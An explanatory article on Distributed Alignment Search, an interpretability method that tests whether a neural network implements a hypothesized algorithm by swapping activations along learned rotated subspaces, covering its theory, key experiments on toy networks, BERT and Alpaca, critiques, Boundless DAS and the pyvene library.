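# Distributed Alignment Search: finding the subspaces of a neural network that carry causal variables

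## How swapping activations tests whether a network follows an algorithm

Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) tests whether a trained neural network carries out an algorithm that a researcher has written down in advance. Atticus Geiger, Zhengxuan Wu, Christopher Potts, Thomas Icard and Noah Goodman introduced it in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). DAS is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out what networks compute internally. It is based on the theory of causal abstraction, which specifies when a simple causal model faithfully summarizes a complicated one.

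A network's answers alone rarely show which algorithm it runs. For example, a language model asked which month comes six months after August could step six places around a cycle of twelve. It could also treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 to February. Both algorithms give the same answer to every such question and differ only in their intermediate quantities. With DAS, a researcher looks for those quantities inside the network and tests each candidate by changing it and observing the output.

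### The network and the algorithm

As a network processes an input, each layer produces an *activation vector*, a list with one number per neuron. A language model has such a vector at every layer for every token (a word or a piece of one). Most language models are transformers, which carry a running vector, the *residual stream*, through the whole network at each token position. According to an article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series on the internals of transformers, attention layers alternate with MLP layers, and each takes its input from the residual stream and adds its result back. Attention layers move information between token positions. An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It expands the vector, applies a non-linear function and projects the result back to the original width.

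The algorithm takes the form of a *high-level causal model*, a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. Geiger and colleagues explain their method with the logical operation AND. The inputs $P$ and $Q$ are each true or false. The variable $V_1$ copies $P$, $V_2$ copies $Q$, and the output $V_3$ is true only if $V_1$ and $V_2$ are both true.

Their network for the same task has two inputs, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and two hidden neurons:

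$$H_1 = x_1\cos 20^\circ - x_2\sin 20^\circ, \qquad H_2 = x_1\sin 20^\circ + x_2\cos 20^\circ$$

Its output is $O = H_1 + H_2 - 1.8$, which counts as True if it is above zero. Since cos 20° is about 0.94 and sin 20° about 0.34, the four possible inputs give these values, rounded to two decimals:

| Input (x1, x2) | H1 | H2 | O | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.00 | 0.00 | −1.80 | False |
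| (1, 0) | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | False |
| (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | False |
| (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | True |

So the network solves AND on every input, but it may or may not do so using variables like $V_1$ and $V_2$. The network is itself a causal model, with neurons as its variables and weights defining its rules, so we can run the same experiments on it as on the algorithm.

### Swapping a value from one input into another

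An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value instead of the one its rule would give, then recomputes everything that depends on it. On the input (False, True) the algorithm outputs False, but setting $V_1$ to True makes it output True. Interventions work on the network too. On (0, 1) it outputs −1.20, and fixing $H_1$ at 1.34 raises the output to 0.48, which flips the answer. But $H_1$ never exceeds 0.94 in the table, so no input produces 1.34. How the network responds to a value that never occurs may have little bearing on how it normally works.

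An *interchange intervention* sets part of a network to a value that part takes on a real input. The researcher runs the network on a *source* input, records the part's value, and then runs the network on a *base* input with that part fixed at the recorded value. Many researchers call this activation patching, although Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, note that others use that name more loosely, for instance for setting activations to zero.

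Comparing a swap in the network with a swap in the algorithm requires an *alignment*, which assigns each high-level variable $X$ a set of neurons $\Pi_X$ that stands for it and a function $\tau_X$ that translates the values of those neurons into values of $X$. For the inputs and the output, the translation follows from how people use the network (an input of 1 means True, and a positive $O$ means True). For $V_1$ and $V_2$, the alignment is a hypothesis, and the obvious first guess pairs $V_1$ with $H_1$ and $V_2$ with $H_2$.

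The algorithm is a *constructive causal abstraction* of the network, under a given alignment, if intervening and translating give the same result in either order. One can intervene on the network and translate the resulting state into the algorithm's terms. Or one can translate the input and the intervention first, and carry them out in the algorithm. With $\mathcal{L}$ for the low-level model (the network), $\mathcal{H}$ for the high-level one, and $I \leftarrow i$ for an intervention that sets the neurons $I$ to the values $i$, the condition is

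$$\tau\big(\mathcal{L}_{I \leftarrow i}(x)\big) = \mathcal{H}_{\tau(I \leftarrow i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

for every input $x$ and every intervention. Swaps between inputs cover only part of this, because they reach only the values that inputs produce. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, define the restricted condition as a weaker relation of its own, interchange abstraction, for cases where nobody can check the full one.

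Now take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. In the algorithm, $V_1$ is True on the source and $V_2$ is True on the base, so swapping $V_1$ gives True. In the network, $H_1$ is 0.60 on the source, and $H_2$ keeps its base value of 0.94:

$$0.60 + 0.94 - 1.8 = -0.26$$

The network outputs False. This one counterexample refutes exact abstraction under this alignment, even though the network gets every ordinary input right. The mismatch occurs because changing $x_1$ from 0 to 1 adds 0.94 to $H_1$ and 0.34 to $H_2$, but swapping $H_1$ transfers only the 0.94. If $H_2$ had also increased by 0.34, the output would have been 0.08.

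### Scoring an imperfect match

Exact abstraction is unlikely in networks that have learned complex tasks from data, so researchers use a graded measure. *Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions after which the network's output matches the one the high-level model predicts. With one source per swap, and $\mathcal{X}$ for the set of inputs,

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|^2}\sum_{b,\,s\,\in\,\mathcal{X}} \mathbb{1}\Big[\tau\big(\mathcal{L}_{s\to b}\big) = \mathcal{H}_{s\to b}\Big]$$

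Here $\mathcal{L}_{s\to b}$ is the network's output on base $b$ after a swap from source $s$, $\mathcal{H}_{s\to b}$ is the algorithm's output after the matching swap, and the bracket is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. If $k$ variables each take their value from a different source, the sum runs over all combinations of one base and $k$ sources, and the divisor becomes $|\mathcal{X}|^{k+1}$.

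The AND network has sixteen pairs of base and source. When $H_1$ is swapped, the network's output matches the algorithm's on fifteen of them, an IIA of 94%, and the pair worked through above is the only failure. This score is less impressive than it sounds, because the algorithm predicts False for twelve of the sixteen swaps, so a network that always output False would score 75%. The score also depends on which swaps a researcher tests. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues make this explicit by defining IIA as an average over a chosen probability distribution of interventions. If base and source are always the same input, the swap does nothing and IIA equals ordinary accuracy on the task.

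### Why neurons may be the wrong place to look

If a swap fails, the researcher may have matched the variable with the wrong neurons, or the variable may have no neurons of its own.

Before DAS, researchers dealt with a bad match by trying one alignment after another and keeping the best. This is quick in the AND network, because only one other alignment gives each variable its own neuron. It pairs $V_1$ with $H_2$ and $V_2$ with $H_1$, and it does worse, since swapping $H_2$ in place of $V_1$ agrees with the algorithm on only eleven of the sixteen pairs. But the number of alignments grows fast with the size of the network. With sixteen neurons and two variables, each neuron can be assigned to either variable or to neither, which makes $3^{16}$ assignments, about 43 million. When there are too many alignments to try them all, the search may miss the best one.

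The other possible problem is that every candidate in the search relied on the assumption that different variables occupy separate groups of neurons, so more searching would not have helped. Geiger and colleagues call this assumption localist and see no reason to accept it in advance. They prefer the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky's 1986 description of concepts in neural networks as patterns across many neurons, with each neuron taking part in several patterns. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which is otherwise critical of how people use DAS, also treats the localist assumption as too restrictive for deep networks.

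DAS removes both limits. It replaces the brute-force search with gradient descent, the step-by-step optimisation also used to train networks, and looks for variables along any direction in activation space.

### Swapping in rotated coordinates

In the AND network the right directions are easy to find, because the weights do nothing except rotate the pair $(x_1, x_2)$ by 20°. Rotating the activation vector by −20° undoes that:

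$$Y_1 = H_1\cos 20^\circ + H_2\sin 20^\circ = x_1, \qquad Y_2 = -H_1\sin 20^\circ + H_2\cos 20^\circ = x_2$$

Each new coordinate now holds exactly one of the algorithm's variables, while each neuron holds a mixture of the two. Repeat the failed experiment with $Y_1$ in place of $H_1$. The base (0, 1) has rotated coordinates (0, 1) and the source (1, 1) has (1, 1). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (1, 1). Rotating back by 20° gives $H_1 = 0.60$ and $H_2 = 1.28$, and the network carries on from there:

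$$0.60 + 1.28 - 1.8 = 0.08$$

The output is True, as the algorithm predicts. The network's output also matches the algorithm's prediction for the other fifteen pairs, so IIA is 100%. This swap gives the network the activation vector it computes for the input (1, 1), whereas the earlier swap gave it (0.60, 0.94), which no input produces.

The procedure of rotating, swapping and rotating back is a *distributed interchange intervention*. In general, let $h_b$ be the activation vector on the base and $h_{s_1}, \dots, h_{s_k}$ the vectors on $k$ sources. Let $R$ be the *alignment map*, an invertible function that re-expresses activations in new coordinates. The definition permits any such function, and DAS uses a rotation. Divide the new space into subspaces $Y_0, Y_1, \dots, Y_k$ at right angles to one another, with one of $Y_1, \dots, Y_k$ for each variable to be swapped. The vector that replaces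 $h_b$ is then

$$h^* = R^{-1}\Big(\mathrm{Proj}_{Y_0}(R\,h_b) + \sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{Proj}_{Y_j}(R\,h_{s_j})\Big)$$

where $\mathrm{Proj}_{Y_j}$ keeps the part of a vector that lies in $Y_j$ and discards the rest. The subspace $Y_0$ holds everything that stays at its base value. In the example that was $Y_2$, the other variable. In a large network most of the vector may have nothing to do with the algorithm, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) gives this irrelevant activity a subspace of its own.

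With a single source the formula becomes much simpler. $Y_0$ and $Y_1$ together make up the whole space, so the part of $R\,h_b$ in $Y_0$ is $R\,h_b$ minus its part in $Y_1$. Substituting this and multiplying out gives

$$h^* = h_b + P\,(h_s - h_b), \qquad P = R^{-1}\,\mathrm{Proj}_{Y_1}R$$

For a rotation, $P$ is the orthogonal projection onto the chosen subspace, written in the original neuron coordinates. The intervention takes the difference between source and base, keeps the part that lies in the subspace, and adds it to the base. In the AND example, the difference is (0.94, 0.34), which points along the $Y_1$ direction, so $P$ keeps all of it, whereas the neuron swap kept the 0.94 and dropped the 0.34.

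### What the rotation leaves alone

None of this alters the network's weights. A rotation loses no information and its inverse restores the original numbers exactly, so rotating and rotating back without a swap leaves every output as it was. One can even rewrite the AND network in the new coordinates. Since $H_1 + H_2$ equals $1.28\,Y_1 + 0.60\,Y_2$, its output is

$$O = 1.28\,Y_1 + 0.60\,Y_2 - 1.8$$

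and the four inputs give the same four outputs as in the table. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues use the term bijective translation for such a rewriting and treat the two versions as equivalent descriptions of one causal system. The new description makes a different set of interventions easy to express. "Replace $Y_1$" moves both neurons at once in a fixed proportion, which no replacement of a single neuron can do.

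Lorenz and Tull point out that the early work on DAS introduced this operation without defining the abstraction relation it was meant to test. Under their definition, the relation holds if the algorithm is an ordinary interchange abstraction of the network once the network is translated into the new coordinates. The negative result for the AND network therefore applied to one choice of axes. A positive result is also open to question, because Sutter and colleagues dispute that a successful swap is enough to show that the network uses the subspace when it runs normally.

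The same one-source formula works on full-sized language models. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) applied it to the residual stream of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B to find out how Llama answers questions about months. The high-level model has variables for the starting month, the number of months to add and the resulting month. Suppose the base asks for two months after April and the source for six months after October. Swapping only the starting month should make Llama answer December, two months after October. With eight-dimensional subspaces at the last token, such swaps succeeded almost every time just before the MLP in layer 18. Immediately after that MLP, the IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while the IIA for the resulting month reached 100%. This is what we would expect if Llama combines the two inputs at that point.

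Feucht and colleagues then swapped activations from month questions into plain addition prompts such as "6+8=". If the model works with a cycle of twelve, the sum 14 should never appear. In over 60% of these swaps, the model output the ordinary sum, such as 14 for six months after August, or that sum plus 100. It never output a month. This is good evidence for the second of the two routes to February. The AND network's rotation angle can be worked out from its weights, but no one could find a rotation for Llama by hand, so they had to learn their subspaces from examples of swaps.

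## Learning the rotation, and why it is only a rotation

DAS finds the rotation by gradient descent, using the high-level model's outputs as targets. The researcher freezes the weights of a network that has already learned the task. The high-level model is also fixed, so only the matrix $R$ changes during the search.

### The training loop

Each training example contains a base input, one or more source inputs, a choice of variables to swap, and a label. The label is the high-level model's output after that swap, which may differ from the right answer for the base. In the AND example, swapping $V_1$ from (1, 1) into (0, 1) has the label True, although AND is false on (0, 1). One step of training then goes as follows:

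1. Carry out the distributed interchange intervention with the current $R$, and record the probability that the network then gives to each possible output.
2. Compute the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the network gives the label a high probability.
3. Calculate how the loss depends on $R$, and adjust $R$ slightly to reduce it.

Write $y^*$ for the label and $p_R$ for the network's output probabilities after the swap. The search then looks for

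$$\min_{R}\;\sum_{b,\,s_1,\dots,s_k} -\log p_R\big(y^* \mid b, s_1,\dots,s_k\big)$$

where $R$ must be orthogonal. The sum runs over all combinations of base and sources, but in practice researchers train on a sample.

IIA would not work as a training target because it changes only in jumps. In the AND network, for example, swaps of $V_1$ score 100% whenever the first new axis lies between 14° and 23° from the $H_1$ axis. IIA is flat across that range, so gradient descent has no slope to follow, whereas cross-entropy changes smoothly with the angle.

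To keep $R$ orthogonal, Geiger and colleagues use a standard software routine that can only produce orthogonal matrices. These include reflections as well as rotations, but the difference does not matter here because flipping the sign of a coordinate leaves its subspace unchanged. The loss depends only on the network's final output and does not directly constrain the values inside the subspace.

The researcher must still choose the high-level model, the layer, the token position and the number of dimensions for each variable (a later method, Boundless DAS, learns that number). Trying another layer or number of dimensions means training another rotation. The researcher must also know enough about the task to generate inputs on which the variables take different values.

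### Comparing pairs of objects

The first experiment in the DAS paper used a hierarchical equality task, which psychologists have long used to study reasoning about relations. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is True if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, or (w = x) = (y = z). So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are True, while (A, B, C, C) is False. Geiger and colleagues represented each object as a random vector and trained a three-layer network, which reached perfect accuracy even on vectors absent from its training data.

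The natural algorithm works out the two equalities and then compares them. Geiger and colleagues also tried two algorithms with a single intermediate variable. One stores only whether w = x, and the other stores w itself and leaves all the work to the last step. All three solve the task. For each one they trained a rotation on 640,000 counterfactual examples, split evenly between True and False, so that guessing scores 0.50. With 16 neurons per layer and an intervention size of 8 dimensions per variable, the IIA was:

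| Variables and method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities, learned rotation | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Both equalities, brute-force search over neurons | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Both equalities, nearest neuron-aligned alignment | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Left equality only, learned rotation | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| First object only, learned rotation | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

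At layer 1 the learned rotation matches the two equalities perfectly, and neither neuron-based method comes close. One of these methods is a brute-force search, which tried only blocks of adjacent neurons. The other rounds the learned rotation to the nearest alignment in which every new axis coincides with a single neuron. This rounded alignment scored higher than the search, so the search had missed a better assignment of neurons.

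The 0.90 for the left equality probably reflects an incomplete search rather than a fact about the network. The training data for both equalities include swaps of one variable at a time, so a rotation that scores 1.00 on them should also work for the left equality alone. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the matrix the search starts from.

A subspace that behaves like "w = x" might hold w and x separately, to be compared later in the network. To check, Geiger and colleagues froze the first rotation and trained a second one inside the left-equality subspace, looking for half of its dimensions that act as w. Swapping those dimensions should replace the first object in the base and leave x unchanged. The IIA was 0.51, no better than chance, and they conclude that the network stores the relation itself and not the objects. This test adds little, however, because DAS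 had already failed to find w in the whole layer (0.52), so a search of part of the layer was bound to fail too.

### One word inside another in BERT

The second experiment used BERT, a language model with 12 layers and 768 dimensions per token. The task came from MoNLI, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one word, and the model must judge whether the first sentence entails the second. Talking to someone in a taxi entails talking to someone in a car, because every taxi is a car. Negation reverses the direction of entailment, so not playing instruments entails not playing sitars, but people who are not playing sitars may still be playing other instruments. The high-level model therefore has one variable for whether the sentences contain a negation and one for whether the differing word in the first sentence entails its counterpart in the second.

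Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT until it solved the task perfectly. A rotation over all token positions at once would have been too large to train, so they learned a rotation only for the marker token that BERT uses for its final classification. At layer 9, with 256 dimensions for each variable, IIA was 1.00. It was 0.67 at layer 7 and 0.86 at layer 11, and the closest score from an alignment to neurons was 0.51.

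This time the second rotation succeeded. The entailment subspace at layer 9 contained a smaller subspace for the identity of a single word, with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98 depending on the size. Geiger and colleagues conclude that the apparent entailment variable is a "data structure" made of two word identities.

That changes the explanation of how BERT solves the task. The first result suggests that BERT has worked out by layer 9 whether one word entails the other. The second suggests that layer 9 still holds the two words separately and that later layers compare them. Both accounts predict the same outcome for a swap of the whole subspace, because swapping both words also swaps the relation between them. They predict different outcomes for smaller swaps. If the subspace holds both words and the base pair is "dog" and "animal", replacing only "animal" with "poodle" should reverse the answer,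 but a subspace that held only a yes or a no would have no separate part for "animal" to replace. So even a perfect IIA for a variable doesn't show whether the network has already computed that variable or only holds the information needed to compute it.

The scores from both experiments are the best of three random seeds, measured on the training data. Scores can vary substantially between seeds. A 2026 blog post, *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search*, reports a replication of the MoNLI experiment in which three seeds gave 0.87, 0.89 and 0.95.

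### Can a rotation fit anything?

An orthogonal matrix of width $d$ has $d(d-1)/2$ free parameters. That is 294,528 for BERT's 768 dimensions, while the MoNLI rotation for both variables was trained on only 24,000 examples. With so many parameters, DAS might find a rotation that produces the right outputs by chance, even if the network does not implement the causal model.

Geiger and colleagues tested this on untrained networks with random weights, whose accuracy on the equality task was at chance. They kept the input at 16 dimensions and varied the width of the hidden layer. In small networks, training the rotation did not raise IIA. IIA began to rise once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the input, and reached 0.64 for a layer 256 times as wide, according to the blog post. Geiger and colleagues take the test as evidence that DAS cannot build new behaviour out of random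 structure. That holds for networks of the size in their main experiment, but in very wide networks a rotation can extract some of the behaviour even though the network never learned it.

They did not run this check on BERT, but the blog post reports one. On a BERT with fully random weights, IIA was between 0.36 and 0.39, below the 0.50 expected from guessing. On the trained BERT, IIA fell to about 0.50 when the labels were shuffled or the variables were random. The training loss stayed high in both cases, so the rotation could not memorise the wrong labels. This is reassuring about the MoNLI result, but the post notes that it covers only obviously wrong high-level models. A plausible but wrong model would be a harder test.

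### Why the map is linear

Geiger and colleagues defend their choice of a rotation over other invertible functions mainly on practical grounds. They say non-linear maps are harder to compute, and they expect networks to rarely need them because the connections between neurons are linear. They accept that a rotation would score below 100% if a variable lay along a curved surface in activation space.

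The choice also fits the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that networks encode information in linear subspaces. Not everyone accepts this hypothesis, and *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites a growing list of apparent exceptions, such as language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. DAS can still handle a circle, because it fits in a two-dimensional plane that a rotation can isolate and swap whole. Other shapes may be harder to isolate this way.

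Some researchers use a wider class of linear maps. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, for instance, $R$ can be any invertible matrix. For a one-dimensional subspace, the swap then has the form

$$h^* = h_b + u\,\big(v\cdot(h_s - h_b)\big), \qquad v\cdot u = 1$$

The swap measures the difference between source and base along $v$ and moves the base along $u$. A rotation forces $u$ and $v$ to be the same unit vector. With a general matrix they can differ, so the swap can measure one property of the inputs and push the network along an unrelated direction. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues argue that even rotations do not fully rule out such false connections.

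### What an unrestricted map can do

If a little more freedom brings some risk, complete freedom makes the test empty. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that solves it. The theorem covers swaps between inputs, the kind that DAS uses. It needs four further assumptions:

- One could list all the possible inputs one after another, even if the list never ended. This is true of text and of digital images.
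- The network never gives two different inputs the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that produces it.
- The network is deep and wide enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in every layer.

These conditions are mild. For example, the second holds with probability one in a transformer with random initial weights, if one ignores rounding.

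The proof works because inputs produce only a countable set of activation vectors in a continuous space, so most vectors in that space never come from an input. This makes it possible to build the map in two stages. On the vectors that inputs produce, the map assigns new coordinates so that no two inputs share a value in any coordinate. Each coordinate alone then identifies the input, which determines the value of every variable in the algorithm.

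The other stage deals with swaps. When base and source differ, a swap creates a combination of coordinates that no input produces. The swapped coordinate identifies the source and the spare one identifies the base, so together they determine the answer the algorithm would give. The inverse map is not yet defined for this combination, so we can choose to send it to an unused activation vector for which the network gives that answer. Each answer has uncountably many such vectors, so an unused one is always available.

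In this construction, the map carries out the whole algorithm, and the network only turns the result into an output. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting, and the theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) recounts a similar problem in philosophy. Early theories held that a physical system performs a computation if some mapping links the system's states to those of the computation. "Triviality arguments" then convinced many philosophers that this standard was too easy to meet.

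The experiments in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* go beyond the theorem by including networks that cannot do the task. Sutter and colleagues used reversible neural networks, which are non-linear but invertible, as alignment maps and measured IIA on held-out examples. On the equality task, their most complex maps reached an IIA of over 80% on networks with random weights. In trained networks, rotations reproduced the drop in IIA after layer 1 that the DAS paper found, but non-linear maps had near-perfect IIA at every layer. The conclusion that the two equalities are available at layer 1 and not later therefore depends on requiring the map to be linear.

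They also tested language models on indirect object identification. A sentence introduces Juana and Kristi, then says Kristi gave a mango to someone, and the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. The models came from Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from different stages of training. With non-linear maps, IIA reached 100% on randomly initialised models of every size they tried, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest do not learn the task even with full training.

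### What follows for rotations

The theorem does not extend to rotations. A rotation applies the same projection to every pair of inputs, so the destination of each swap cannot be chosen separately. Consistent with this, IIA with a linear map in the Pythia experiments came close to 100% only in the fully trained model, and it roughly followed the model's task accuracy during training. But it sometimes exceeded that accuracy, so even a linear map may itself learn part of the task.

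The theorem does affect how to interpret a rotation's score. If IIA is low, the network may lack the variable or may encode it non-linearly. A non-linear map could show which is true, but if the map is flexible enough, a high score is little evidence that the network encodes the variable. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and offer no general solution. They recommend linear maps when there is independent reason to think the network encodes the variable linearly.

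One of their additional experiments suggests a more useful check, which is to train the maps on one set of names and test them on another. Even the complex maps now failed on the randomly initialised model, while on the trained model the non-linear map was still perfect and the linear one still scored reasonably well. So the perfect scores on random models seem to have depended on using the same names in training and testing. Geiger, Harding and Icard likewise argue that questions about which mappings to allow are best considered in terms of generalisation and prediction.

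Restricting the map does not guarantee a single answer either. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network on exclusive-or (true when exactly one of two inputs is true) and tested two algorithms for it. They used only groups of neurons, with no rotation, and still found 159 alignments with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm. Across many such networks, fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect alignment. The number of perfect alignments fell when one network had to learn several logical functions at once, up to about four, which may mean that networks trained on more tasks allow fewer rival explanations.

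## Boundless DAS, the Alpaca study and the pyvene library

Plain DAS learns which directions to swap, but the researcher must decide how many. If the subspace is too small, it cannot hold the variable, and if it is too large, the swap also overwrites information that should have kept its base value. Testing every size would mean training a separate rotation for each, up to 1,024 for a vector with 1,024 dimensions, so in practice researchers try a few and may miss the one that works. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, replaced this search with Boundless DAS, which learns the size together with the rotation.

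### Learning the size of a subspace

The order of the rotated coordinates is arbitrary, so a rotation can always place the directions that matter for one variable next to each other. Boundless DAS therefore gives each variable an unbroken run of coordinates and only has to learn where the run starts and ends. For variable $j$ these ends are the boundaries $b_j$ and $b_{j+1}$, which can take any value between 0 and the number of dimensions $d$. Coordinate $k$ then has the mask value

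$$(M_j)_k = \sigma\!\left(\frac{k-b_j}{\beta}\right)\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{b_{j+1}-k}{\beta}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so the first factor is near 1 well above the lower boundary, and the second is near 1 well below the upper one. The temperature $\beta$ controls how gradual the change is.

The mask turns the swap into a blend:

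$$h^* = R^{-1}\Big(\big(1-\textstyle\sum_j M_j\big)\circ R\,h_b + \sum_j M_j\circ R\,h_{s_j}\Big)$$

Here $\circ$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. A coordinate with a mask value of 0.4 gets 60% of its value from the base and 40% from the source. If every mask value is 0 or 1, the formula reduces to the ordinary distributed interchange intervention.

Take eight dimensions and one variable with boundaries at 2.5 and 5.5. The mask values at two temperatures are:

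| Coordinate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At β = 2 every coordinate is partly swapped. At β = 0.1 the swap affects almost nothing except coordinates 3, 4 and 5.

A soft mask gives gradient descent a slope to follow. Moving a boundary from 2.5 to 2.6 slightly changes every mask value, so the gradient of the loss indicates whether the run should grow or shrink. With a hard mask, the same move would change nothing. Wu and colleagues annealed the temperature β, gradually lowering it from 50 to 0.1 during training. For evaluation they set every mask value to 0 or 1, so the IIA they report comes from swapping whole coordinates rather than blending them.

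One such search took about an hour and a half on a single A100 graphics processor. At that rate, trying every subspace size for a 4,096-dimensional vector would take more than eight months at one layer and token.

### The price-tagging experiment

Wu and colleagues used the method on a language model not trained specifically for the task. They chose Alpaca, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters, 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions per token, made by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA to follow instructions. Finding a suitable task was hard because the models available at the time, with 7 to 30 billion parameters, could not solve most of the multi-step problems they tried.

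The task they settled on gives Alpaca two limits, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and then an amount. Alpaca must answer yes if the amount lies between the limits and no if it does not. Wu and colleagues kept the two limits between 2.50 and 7.50 dollars apart, because Alpaca made too many errors outside that range. Within it, accuracy was 85%. They compared four algorithms:

- **Left boundary:** one true-or-false variable records whether the amount is above the lower limit, and the last step does the rest.
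- **Left and right boundary:** a second variable records whether the amount is below the upper limit, and the answer is yes if both are true.
- **Midpoint distance:** the algorithm computes the midpoint of the two limits and checks whether the amount is within half the bracket's width of it. Only the midpoint is aligned.
- **Bracket identity:** one variable stores both limits, and the last step compares the amount with them.

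All four always give the right answer, so only swaps can tell them apart. Suppose the base asks whether 1.50 dollars is between 2.50 and 7.50, and the source asks whether 9.50 dollars is between 3.50 and 8.50. The right answer to both is no. But the source amount is above its lower limit and the base amount is below its upper limit, so swapping the left-boundary variable should produce a yes. A yes would also rule out the simpler explanation that the subspace holds the dollar amount itself, because the swap would then compare 9.50 with the base's limits and the answer would still be no.

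For each algorithm, Wu and colleagues trained on 20,000 examples at seven layers and at every token from the first digit of the amount to the end of the prompt. They kept the best of three random seeds. The highest IIA at any layer and token was:

| Algorithm | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
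| Midpoint distance | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The two boundary algorithms have an IIA that matches or exceeds Alpaca's accuracy of 0.85. IIA can exceed accuracy because a swap sometimes moves the model into a state where it answers better. The other two algorithms do little better than a random rotation.

For the boundary variables, IIA is high around layer 10 at token 75, just after the amount. It drops at the next four tokens and is high again at the final token in later layers. Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca has finished the comparisons by token 75 and later copies the results to the token where it produces its answer.

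In successful runs, each variable used 5–10% of the dimensions, or roughly 200 to 400. One direction is enough to represent a yes-or-no value, so this is probably the size training settled on and not the smallest that would work. In unsuccessful runs, the boundaries closed until the subspace had no dimensions left.

### Changing the prompts and the network

The rotation matrix has 16.8 million entries, so it could easily fit incidental features of the training prompts. Wu and colleagues checked for this by testing learned rotations on other kinds of prompts.

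In its most informative check, the Alpaca study trained a rotation for the left boundary only on prompts with limits of 5.49 and 8.49, then tested it on prompts with limits of 2.51 and 5.51. The best IIA was 0.94 with the training limits and 0.95 with the new ones. A subspace that recorded only whether the amount was above 5.49 would have failed with the new limits, so this one appears to track whether the amount is above whatever lower limit the prompt gives.

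The remaining checks used both boundaries, for which the original score was 0.86. Adding one of twenty irrelevant sentences at the start, such as one about sleepy koalas, lowered the score to 0.83. Asking for "True" or "False" instead of yes or no also lowered it to 0.83, and the alignment got worse mainly in the top layers at the final token, where the model's state already depends on which word it is about to output.

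On 1,000 prompts that Alpaca got wrong, IIA was still 0.71. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model uses the same mechanism on these prompts and narrowly misses the right answer. But the score is hard to interpret, because a swap that has no effect leaves the wrong answer unchanged, and this counts as a success whenever the algorithm predicts a changed answer.

Two further controls measure what the search can achieve without real structure to find. The first replaced the learned rotation with a random one at layer 10 and token 75, which lowered IIA from 0.83 to 0.53. The second ran Boundless DAS on the first layer of a LLaMA-7B with random weights, which could not do the task. IIA ranged from 0% to 69% depending on the token, while always giving the most common label would score 66%. The search had found a subspace that made "yes" or "no" more likely without distinguishing between them,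 and it could also find one for the words "dog" and "give". IIA for this network fell to 0% on every robustness check. An IIA near 0.70 on this task is therefore weak evidence of real structure unless it holds up when the prompts change.

Wu and colleagues think that an IIA of 100% identifies a correct causal structure, though perhaps not the only one. They also think that a low IIA does not show that the structure is missing, because the network may encode the variable non-linearly or follow an algorithm that nobody thought to test. Alpaca's accuracy was 85%, whereas all four algorithms are always right, so they can be expected to get only partial support. An algorithm that also predicted Alpaca's mistakes could in principle reach 100%.

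### Running DAS with pyvene

The code for Boundless DAS is in the repository of pyvene, an open-source Python library for interventions on networks built with the PyTorch framework. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *pyvene*, describe a design in which the researcher writes an intervention as a short list of settings instead of new code for each model. One of their examples looks for a country's capital in GPT-2:

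| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Layer | 8 |
| Component | Output of the whole layer (the residual stream) |
| Intervention type | Low-rank rotation |
| Number of dimensions | 1 |
| Token position | The country's name |
| Base and source | "The capital of Spain is" and "The capital of Italy is" |
| Label | "Rome" |

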